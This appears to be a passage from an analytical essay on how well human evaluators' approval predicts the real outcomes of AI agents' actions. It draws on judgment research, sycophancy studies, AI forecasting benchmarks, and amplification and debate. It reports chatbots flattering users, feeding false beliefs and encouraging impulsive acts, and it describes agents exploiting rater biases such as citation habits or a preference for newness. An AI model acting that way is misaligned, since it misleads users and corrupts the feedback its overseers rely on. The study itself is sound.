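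This confusion affects discrimination as well as calibration. The clinicians expected more benefit from warfarin and bisphosphonates than from the other two treatments. That ranking matches the relative reductions better than the absolute benefits. The evidence is too imprecise to rank all four treatments with confidence, and the warfarin estimate covers a shorter period. Still, an agent that trusted these forecasts could easily choose the wrong treatment.

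Morgan and colleagues also found that clinicians who expected more benefit from a treatment recommended it to a larger share of similar patients, with a correlation of 0.46 for warfarin. Those who estimated a benefit near 1 percent recommended it to about 35 percent of such patients, while the typical clinician, who estimated 50 percent, recommended it to about 60 percent. So a fiftyfold difference in expected benefit went with less than a doubling of approval. Clinicians seem to rely on guidelines and habit as well as forecasts, which limits the damage from a bad forecast. It may also be that clinicians expect more benefit from a treatment because they already like it.

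### Replacing the judge with a formula

To build a model of a judge, researchers record the judge's ratings of many cases and find the weights on the available facts that best reproduce those ratings. They then use the weights to rate new cases. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, a term that has a different meaning in statistics.

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built models of 29 clinicians who had used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The models' ratings were slightly more accurate than the clinicians' own. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, put this result beside three others. The figures are validities:

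| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Formula fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| First-year graduate grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

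The models beat the judges every time, but the formulas in the "random weights" column did about as well as the models, or better. Dawes chose those weights by chance and made sure only that each fact counted in the right direction, so that better test scores raised the prediction. Much of the models' advantage therefore came from combining sensible facts consistently, and little came from the judges' sense of which facts matter most.

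### The lens model

The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, explains why a copy can beat the original. It treats the facts available to the judge, called cues, as a lens through which the judge sees the outcome. Researchers fit one formula that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues. They then calculate four numbers:

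- R<sub>e</sub> is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the outcome, so it measures how predictable the outcome is.
- R<sub>s</sub> is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the judge's ratings, so it measures how consistently the judge uses the cues.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the judge weights the cues much as they deserve.
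- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that the formulas omit.

The judge's validity is then

r = G R<sub>e</sub> R<sub>s</sub> + C √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²).

For example, Karelaia and Hogarth found average values of G = 0.81, R<sub>e</sub> = 0.79, R<sub>s</sub> = 0.80 and C = 0.05. The first term is 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 = 0.51, and the second is 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60 = 0.02, so the judge's validity is 0.53. A model of the judge applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency, so R<sub>s</sub> rises to 1 and the second term falls to zero. The model's validity is therefore 0.81 × 0.79 = 0.64.

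The same calculation shows when a model helps less. Here are Karelaia and Hogarth's averages for novices and experts, with the validities they imply:

| | G | R<sub>e</sub> | R<sub>s</sub> | C | Judge | Model of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

A model improves on novices by 0.13 but on experts by only 0.02, mostly because experts know things that the formula leaves out. Experts also worked on less predictable tasks, so the table doesn't show that they are worse judges. Kaufmann and Wittmann found nearly the same gap using a different method. They compared the model with judges on 52 tasks, excluding studies in which judges received feedback. The model did better on 42 of the tasks. Its average advantage was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, though the advantage over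 experts could be due to chance.

These advantages may be somewhat overstated. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that a proper test would apply the model to cases not used to fit it, and most of the studies report no such test.

### What an approval model keeps

An approval-directed agent acts on a model of its judge. A model trained only on one evaluator's ratings, with no information about outcomes, can remove that person's inconsistency, much as averaging many of their ratings would. With the average figures above, and assuming normal distributions, an agent choosing the top-rated of 100 ordinary options would gain about 1.6 standard deviations by using the model and 1.3 by using the evaluator's single rating of each option.

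The evaluator's bias remains, because neither G nor R<sub>e</sub> changes. Suppose the manager of the water utility rates treatment chemicals by their price and their record of meeting standards, and gives no weight to the age of the town's pipes. A model of her ratings will ignore their age too. She might occasionally reject the cheap chemical by luck, but the model will approve it every time. If the agent runs hundreds of similar utilities, it will repeat her mistake in all of them.

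The models that agents use also differ from Goldberg's. A researcher who fits a formula to ten test scores chooses the formula's inputs. A neural network trained on ratings of chatbot replies processes the whole reply, so it can learn that a rater prefers confident language or long answers. It can also learn some of the expert knowledge that a simple formula would lose. It is therefore uncertain how much of the advantage carries over. The advantage probably shrinks when an agent searches for the options the model rates highest, because none of the psychologists' cases came from such a search.

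### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts such as fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to find where they disagreed and ended up mostly agreeing. They concluded that intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues indicate what will happen, and people must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, since people can be equally sure of themselves when neither condition holds.

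Weather forecasting meets both conditions, because the atmosphere follows physical laws and forecasters can check tomorrow's forecast the next day. In one study that Kaufmann and Wittmann include, models of four weather forecasters did no better than the forecasters themselves on any of four temperature and rainfall tasks.

People may need more than results to improve their judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth compared people's judgments before and after practice on 163 tasks, with about 100 practice cases on average. People improved, but the study found no evidence that learning the outcome of each case helped. Information about how the cues relate to the outcome did help. This is consistent with Kahneman and Klein, who had years of practice in mind. A rater learns little from one result when chance plays a large part, and might need thousands of results to learn what someone could explain in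 a sentence.

How well these conditions hold for someone who rates an agent's steps depends on the step. If an agent clicks the wrong button while booking a table, the next screen shows the mistake, and websites work in similar ways, so a rater could become good at judging clicks within days. Corrosion is regular enough for a chemist to predict, but the water manager can't learn to predict it from experience if the first result takes eighteen months. A person who rates a plan to revive a town center has neither a regular environment nor prompt feedback.

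Many people who rate chatbot replies receive no feedback about the consequences of those replies. They choose between two answers to a stranger's question about a lease, for example, without learning whether the stranger kept the apartment. They may become very skilled at predicting what other raters or their supervisors will prefer, because they do get feedback on that. Practice would then make their ratings more consistent but no more accurate as forecasts.

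An agent can also make its evaluator's environment less regular. Over years of reading reports by human writers, an editor may learn that careful citations usually accompany careful research. Training on her approval will then produce agents that cite carefully whatever the quality of their research, so careful citations in their reports will no longer be a sign of careful research.

Feedback can also mislead when judgments affect outcomes. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to identify patients about to develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

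### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even an evaluator who receives prompt feedback usually gets it only about the actions they approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome of a case. Parole is an example. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how Pennsylvania considers long-term prisoners for release after half of their maximum sentence. The parole board can find out how the prisoners it releases behave, but not how those it keeps in prison would have behaved if released.

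Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records of arrests in New York City. Judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the law required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the records of defendants the judges had released.

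Comparing the algorithm with the judges was difficult because, when the algorithm would release someone a judge had jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have returned to court. The judge may have noticed something not in the file, such as how the defendant behaved in court, so the researchers could not assume that jailed defendants resembled released ones with similar records.

Their solution used the fact that courts assign similar cases to judges who differ in strictness. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The algorithm picks 10 of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to jail. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are all on record, so the researchers can compare them fairly with those of the strict judge's 80. The method tests only the choice of which additional defendants to jail, because the algorithm never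 releases anyone whose outcome is missing.

The algorithm chose better than the strict judges did. The judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released missed a court date. In a broader simulation, using the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without more missed dates. These figures are less certain because they rely on estimates of how some jailed defendants would have behaved. Judges may also have had aims that a count of missed court dates doesn't measure, such as keeping a parent with their children.

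Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model of the judges by training an algorithm to predict their decisions. As in Dawes's examples, the model did better than the judges but worse than the algorithm trained on outcomes. Judges' departures from the usual pattern reflected noise more often than insight.

An evaluator of an AI agent also has no record of how rejected proposals would have turned out. Suppose they approve 40 of an agent's 100 proposals and 30 of those work. If half of the 60 rejected proposals would have worked, the evaluator judged 60 of the 100 correctly. If only 6 would have worked, they judged 84 correctly, but the record would be the same.

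Experience therefore corrects too much optimism better than too much pessimism. An evaluator who is too optimistic will see approved actions fail and can become stricter, but one who is too pessimistic about a kind of action will never approve it, and so never learn that it would have worked. Over time, the ratings may drift toward caution about anything unfamiliar. This protects people from some dangerous actions, but the record can't show what benefits they missed. When harms take years to appear, experience corrects neither error in the meantime, because even the approved actions have no outcomes yet.

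## Ratings compared with later outcomes in deployed AI and in institutions

Chatbot companies collect huge numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but rarely learn what happens later to the people who gave them. In the few cases where someone has measured both, the ratings often don't match how much people later benefited, though poor foresight is only one possible reason.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

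On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update led the model to flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and had made several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

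The update did well on most of the checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good, but none tracked flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off |

OpenAI trusted the users over the experts and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for flattery before each release, and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when users like the model.

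The episode shows that ratings can favor flattery, but it provides little evidence about foresight. OpenAI's account doesn't measure how the model's advice affected anyone, and the company withdrew the update within days, before most consequences could appear. Flattery is also visible in the reply itself, so the uneasy experts didn't need to predict anything, and the users may have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it.

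### Thumbs-up for conversations that mislead

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave a higher share of thumbs-up to conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions than to conversations in general. An AI classifier picked out these conversations from more than 500,000 rated interactions. In some, Claude agreed that a user was the victim of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote every message that a user sent to a romantic interest.

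Some users came back to the same conversation, so the transcript also showed what happened next. Users who had sent messages that didn't feel like their own often regretted it, and their ratings were well below average. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Hindsight seems to lower a rating only if the person recognizes the harm. But the classifier often identified the first group by their expressions of regret, so their low ratings partly result from how the researchers found them.

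These users were not randomly assigned to their conversations, so several explanations remain possible. Someone who brings a conspiracy theory to a chatbot may give thumbs-up freely, whatever it replies. Users who choose to rate may also differ from those who don't. Most importantly, nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that disagreed. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so differences between subject areas don't explain it, but differences between users still could.

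A model trained to predict approval may not prefer the same replies that users do. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful replies of this kind, generated 32 replies to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models choose the best. Choosing from more replies had little effect on how likely the chosen reply was to be harmful. Anthropic had trained this model to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. That training seems to have kept the model from favoring such replies as users did, without making it disfavor them.

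### Flattery in randomized experiments

Experiments can show whether flattery itself raises ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. When an online community had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

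The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed their behavior or criticized it. The flattering chatbot had these effects, compared with the critical one:

| What people reported after the chat | Difference |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
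| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% |
| Rating of the chatbot's replies | +9% |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | +13% |

In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of the people who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery.

Better foresight might not have changed these ratings, because the rater is not the only person affected. A user could predict that a friend will never get an apology and still give the chatbot the highest rating. An agent trained on such ratings would serve the user in ways that hurt the friend.

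We also don't know how the conflicts turned out, because the researchers measured everything in the same session and so recorded only people's intentions. In the live chats, no one established who had been at fault, and some people may have been right not to apologize. There was also no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three versions instructed to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary one 59.6 percent and the strongly flattering one 8.7 percent. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 each used one to improve emails they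 had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

The extra-flattering version wasn't rated higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users most of the time. So making a chatbot more flattering doesn't always raise its ratings. People rated the less accurate chatbots higher in that task, but the researchers found no harm to users. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest harm.

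### What happened over the following weeks

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Over three weeks, people with the flattering chatbot consistently found it more helpful than the other groups found theirs, and they felt better after using it.

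But users of the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70. They spent just as much time with other people. The researchers think that effortless understanding from a chatbot leads people to judge their friends by a higher standard. The difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome, so the result needs repeating.

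If the effect is real, users had three weeks to notice it, and their ratings didn't fall. They may have had no way to tell that a chatbot had made an evening with friends slightly disappointing. They may also have judged each conversation accurately, since they were asked whether it had helped, not how it would affect their time with friends. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one.

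The appeal of a friendly chatbot faded within weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, the researchers made some versions seek a personal relationship and others avoid one. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Using these versions for four weeks had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health.

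A developer who trained on first-day ratings would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot a month later. The raters correctly reported how engaging they found it that day, but their tastes changed afterward, and nobody had asked them to predict that.

Ratings of helpfulness did better in this trial. People never found the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful than the distant ones, which fits the lack of any health benefit. The researchers had also assigned people to talk about either emotional matters or politics:

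| Average effect of emotional topics, compared with politics | |
|---|---|
| How likeable people found the AI (0 to 100) | +2.1 |
| How helpful people found it (0 to 100) | −4.3 |
| Emotional health after four weeks (standard deviations) | −0.06 |

Here the helpfulness ratings were consistent with the later outcome, while the likeability ratings suggested the opposite. A developer can't rely on this in general, because Ibrahim's participants also rated flattery as more helpful. Charm seems to inflate helpfulness ratings less than agreement with the user does.

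### Advice that people followed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether people benefit from acting on a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with health, work or relationships or, in the control group, about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group. More than 60 percent followed even high-stakes advice.

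Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference later disappeared. At the follow-up, both groups gave about the same answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better. These later ratings agreed with the well-being questionnaires, which also showed no advantage to discussing a problem over discussing hobbies. The trial had no group that talked to a friend or to nobody, so its results can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did.

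People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this doesn't show that the advice worked. The researchers randomly assigned only the conversations, and participants chose whether to follow the advice. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better a few weeks later. The control group supports this explanation, because people who followed tips about their hobbies improved at least as much.

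Studies of heavy chatbot use have the same difficulty. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned types of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to people's outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the trial can't establish whether heavy use harmed them or people who were already struggling used it more.

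In one small area, an early self-report did track later benefit. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot that challenges people's beliefs about a breakup. After seven days, people who had used it once were less distressed than people who had only filled in questionnaires, and a weaker advantage seemed to remain after a month. The insight people reported after the session partly accounted for the early improvement. Some participants found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable, so asking about insight may predict benefit better than asking about comfort. But the analysis was exploratory, and people who were recovering anyway may have reported more insight.

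### Clicks as a form of approval

Internet companies had a similar problem before chatbots were common, because they tuned their products to immediate responses such as clicks. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured the slow effects of search advertising.

Suppose a results page shows two ads and users click each one 2 percent of the time, which gives 4 clicks per 100 searches. A third ad raises this to 6, so a short test favors it. If users then learn that the ads are rarely useful and click each one only 1.2 percent of the time, the page gets 3.6 clicks, fewer than it started with. (These numbers are invented.)

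To detect this learning, the researchers showed two randomly chosen groups different ads for weeks and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the users had learned. The results led Google to halve the number of search ads on mobile phones, which the researchers estimated would increase long-term revenue.

Google had treated clicks, an immediate response, as a measure of long-term value. The people who clicked hadn't forecast that value badly, because clicking didn't involve a forecast. To correct this, Google measured the later behavior directly, which was possible because users' habits changed within weeks and Google could observe them.

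Clicks can also conflict with what the same person says on reflection. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the two for 806 Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). Each user rated posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen, largely by predicting engagement, and the newest posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's political posts were angrier and more hostile to the other side, and users didn't prefer them, though they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. Users gave their opinions in the same survey, so the study shows a conflict between impulse and judgment but doesn't compare an early judgment with a later result.

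### Student ratings and the next course

Universities have used student ratings to judge teachers for decades, and a few have data on how well those students did later. In the best-known study, *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), the economists Scott Carrell and James West followed more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy.

The academy assigned students to teachers at random in required courses, so popular teachers couldn't attract better students. All sections of a course used the same syllabus and exams. Many courses led to a required second course, so students who had struggled couldn't avoid it. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how much each teacher raised students' results in the first course and in the second.

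Teachers whose students did well in the first course received higher ratings, but higher ratings went with worse results in the follow-on courses. Less experienced teachers tended to produce better results in the first course but worse results later than more experienced teachers did. An agent that chose teachers by their ratings would therefore have produced worse later learning than one that chose at random. The effect on any one student was modest, since a teacher one standard deviation better than average raised scores in the first course by only about 0.05 standard deviations.

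Carrell and West suggested that less experienced teachers may stick to the material on the exam, while experienced ones teach a deeper understanding that helps students later. Another possibility is that students who had an easy first course put less effort into the second. The data couldn't be used to tell which explanation was right.

In *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (2014), Michela Braga, Marco Paccagnella and Michele Pellizzari found a similar conflict at Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to classes at random. Teachers who did more to improve students' later performance received worse ratings. Students also gave lower ratings in bad weather, which suggests that they were partly rating how pleasant the experience had been.

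Evidence from the US Naval Academy supports only part of the original account. *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler et al., 2021) found that teachers who raised scores on a common exam also improved results in the next course, which contradicts the idea that good exam results come at the expense of later learning. Teachers who gave generous grades for work they marked themselves harmed later results, especially if students liked them and thought them easy. The paper suggests that generous grades misled students about how hard the subject was.

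Researchers also disagree about whether students' ratings of a teacher measure how much they learn in that teacher's course. An influential 1981 review by Peter Cohen found a correlation of 0.43 between these ratings and exam results. In 2017, Bob Uttl and colleagues reanalyzed such studies and concluded that small studies had inflated the figure and that the true correlation was close to zero.

The students in these studies bear the consequences themselves, unlike the friend who never gets an apology, so the conflict doesn't come from rating on someone else's behalf. Teachers can influence their own ratings, though, for example by grading generously. Students may also care more about an enjoyable term than about next year's grade, in which case a low rating for a demanding teacher reflects that preference rather than a bad forecast. Asking students to predict their results in the next course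 would help separate these explanations, because ordinary rating forms cover only the course they have just taken.

A change in the students' opinions is a less likely explanation. In 1980, J. U. Overall and Herbert Marsh compared ratings from 100 classes with ratings that the same students gave at least a year later, and found a correlation of 0.83. Defenders of student ratings cite this stability as a sign of quality, although the students never learned how their next course would have gone if someone else had taught the earlier one.

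## Tested ways to extend evaluators' foresight

By late 2026, AI systems could predict many public events about as well as the best human forecasters, at least when forecasting weeks or months ahead. An evaluator could consult such a system about every action an agent proposes. Consulting a team of people that often would be far too slow and expensive.

### AI forecasters and the best people

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters in an ongoing test called ForecastBench. A program generates some of the questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The others come from sites where people bet on or forecast events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its earlier *LLMs Are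 Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated that this would happen in November.

The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In April, superforecasters had still led the nearest AI 80.3 to 75.8 on those questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

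Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute has to estimate how the same people would have done on later questions, and acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

A more important objection for evaluators is that a system could score well on ForecastBench by staying close to the crowd's forecast. The benchmark supplies the current market price with each market question, and Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had clearly beaten that price. An evaluator judging whether a new chemical will damage one town's pipes will have no such price to use.

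The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI "bots" answer the same questions, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well. Because the scoring is logarithmic, −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome four fifths of the probability that the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists these scores for the bot team:

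| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the two 2026 tournaments was too small to distinguish from luck. But four of the ten professionals each beat every bot in the summer, and nine had done so in the spring. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus contest, according to de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company.

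Adding more bots didn't keep improving the team. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, because it included many poor forecasters. An evaluator would do better to average a few good systems than all the available ones.

These results cover short periods. The spring tournament began in January, and its questions had answers by the end of May. Cassi's leading ForecastBench entry was dated May 10, so its July ranking could reflect only questions settled within about two months. Neither test shows whether an AI would foresee lead in the water after eighteen months.

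AI forecasters can also make the same mistakes as people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one within months. An evaluator who had asked an AI for a second opinion would have received the same low estimate.

### Forecasting the effect of an action

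About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen if someone takes an action, than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, though they were preparing a better test.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead an evaluator. Suppose a water utility sends inspectors mainly to streets with old pipes. A main bursts within a year in 20 percent of the inspected streets and 5 percent of the others. A forecast that correctly reports these figures makes inspection look harmful. But among streets with equally old pipes, the rate might be 20 percent with an inspection and 30 percent without one. The evaluator needs the second comparison because it shows the effect of inspection.

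Alexander describes making separate forecasts for every combination of the relevant conditions as a possible solution. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI. This works only if someone includes the right conditions. If nobody mentions the age of the pipes, the forecasts will still be wrong about inspections.

Researchers have trouble testing causal forecasts because they can't rerun history. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting a town's future, but the experiment could show how much less accurate an AI is on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

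### People with an AI assistant

An evaluator could also discuss a forecast with an AI before making the final judgment. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested this in a randomized experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions. One group used an assistant instructed to forecast like a superforecaster, another used one instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and a control group used an older model that gave no numerical forecasts.

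Both assistants improved accuracy by 24 to 28 percent compared with the control group. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the improvement was 41 percent with the good assistant and 29 percent with the bad one. People may have used the bad assistant's facts and ignored its conclusions, or just thought harder because they could argue with it. Because the control group also had some kind of AI, the experiment doesn't show how much either assistant would help compared with working alone.

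The experiment took place when AI forecasters were much less accurate than the best human forecasters. With a 2026 system, the person may be the weaker forecaster and lower accuracy by overruling the system too often, as clinicians do with formulas. The person would still contribute an understanding of which outcomes are worth wanting.

If many evaluators use the same assistant, their errors also become more alike. Suppose the errors of ten evaluators have a correlation of 0.1 when they work alone and 0.6 when they share an assistant. As a fraction of one person's error variance, the variance of their average error rises from 0.19 to 0.64. The assistant would have to reduce each person's error variance by about 70 percent to keep the group's average equally accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that this kind of harm affected the group's forecasts, but their six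 questions may be too few to rule it out.

### Learning from the results of old proposals

A developer could use the results of earlier proposals to train a model to rank new ones, instead of asking for a forecast of each outcome. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas in language technology. For each pair, public leaderboards showed which idea had scored higher on a particular test. The model received the goal and descriptions of both ideas, without their results, and had to pick the winner.

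The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25 percent. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, scored 20.1 percent before training and 77.1 percent afterward. GPT-5, which did not receive this training, scored 61.1 percent.

These results are better than those of the human specialists in Wen and colleagues' study, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The trained model was less accurate when the ideas were close in quality, choosing correctly in 71 percent of the closest pairs and about 85 percent of the others. An agent has to choose among the leading options, which are often close in quality.

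Every model scored below 50 percent outside language technology, in areas such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties. A developer would therefore need past results from the same kind of work. Such results exist for AI methods but are scarce for plans to revive a town center.

The most accurate model gave no reasons for its choices. A version that gave coherent reasons scored 71.4 percent, so an evaluator who wants reasons may have to accept slightly worse predictions. Another version stopped giving reasons during training because it didn't need them to get its reward. A third version gave shallow reasons, such as that an idea was "more recent", though the descriptions included no dates. Even coherent reasons may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

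Mule and colleagues suggest that such a model could pick the best of hundreds of AI-written ideas, but they haven't tested this. That search would be subject to the optimizer's curse and to any bias in the model. For example, most of the trained versions favored newer ideas among the easiest pairs. This may be sensible when newer methods are better, but an agent could exploit it by making an old idea sound new.

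### Predicting what experts will approve

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge safety research by asking them which of two research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a correct answer shows agreement with the researchers but doesn't show that the preferred project would have succeeded.

Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. All the other models scored too close to 50 percent to rule out guessing.

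An approval-directed agent would have to make this kind of prediction. If the best models can barely predict which of two new proposals an expert will prefer, an agent that relies on them will often fail to do what its evaluator would have approved, however good the evaluator's foresight is.

The test provides much less evidence about whether models can foresee results. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, experts overrated AI-written ideas, and every proposal in TASTE was AI-written. A model that predicted the projects' results better than the experts could therefore get a low score. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had used little computing and no web search.

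Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with foresight. Changing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric in their instructions told raters not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but on only 18 pairs.

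### Dividing up the judgment

Christiano's amplification would help an evaluator by dividing a hard judgment into easier ones. The water manager can't easily say how likely the new chemical is to cause lead contamination. But a chemist might estimate a 60 percent chance that it dissolves the protective layer inside lead pipes, and an engineer might estimate a 50 percent chance that the town still has such pipes. If these estimates are independent, the chance of contamination is 30 percent. This works only if someone thinks to ask about the pipes, but once they do, someone can check whether the town has them instead of relying on an estimate.

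Debate is another proposed aid, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges the argument. If one system recommends the chemical, the other has a reason to mention the lead. But if neither system knows about the lead, the debate won't reveal it. The judge may also favor the more persuasive side.

There is little evidence on whether either method improves forecasts of an action's consequences. Most debate experiments have used questions with known answers, such as questions about a story that the judge hadn't read. They can show that debate helps people find the truth in a text, but the judge didn't need to predict anything.

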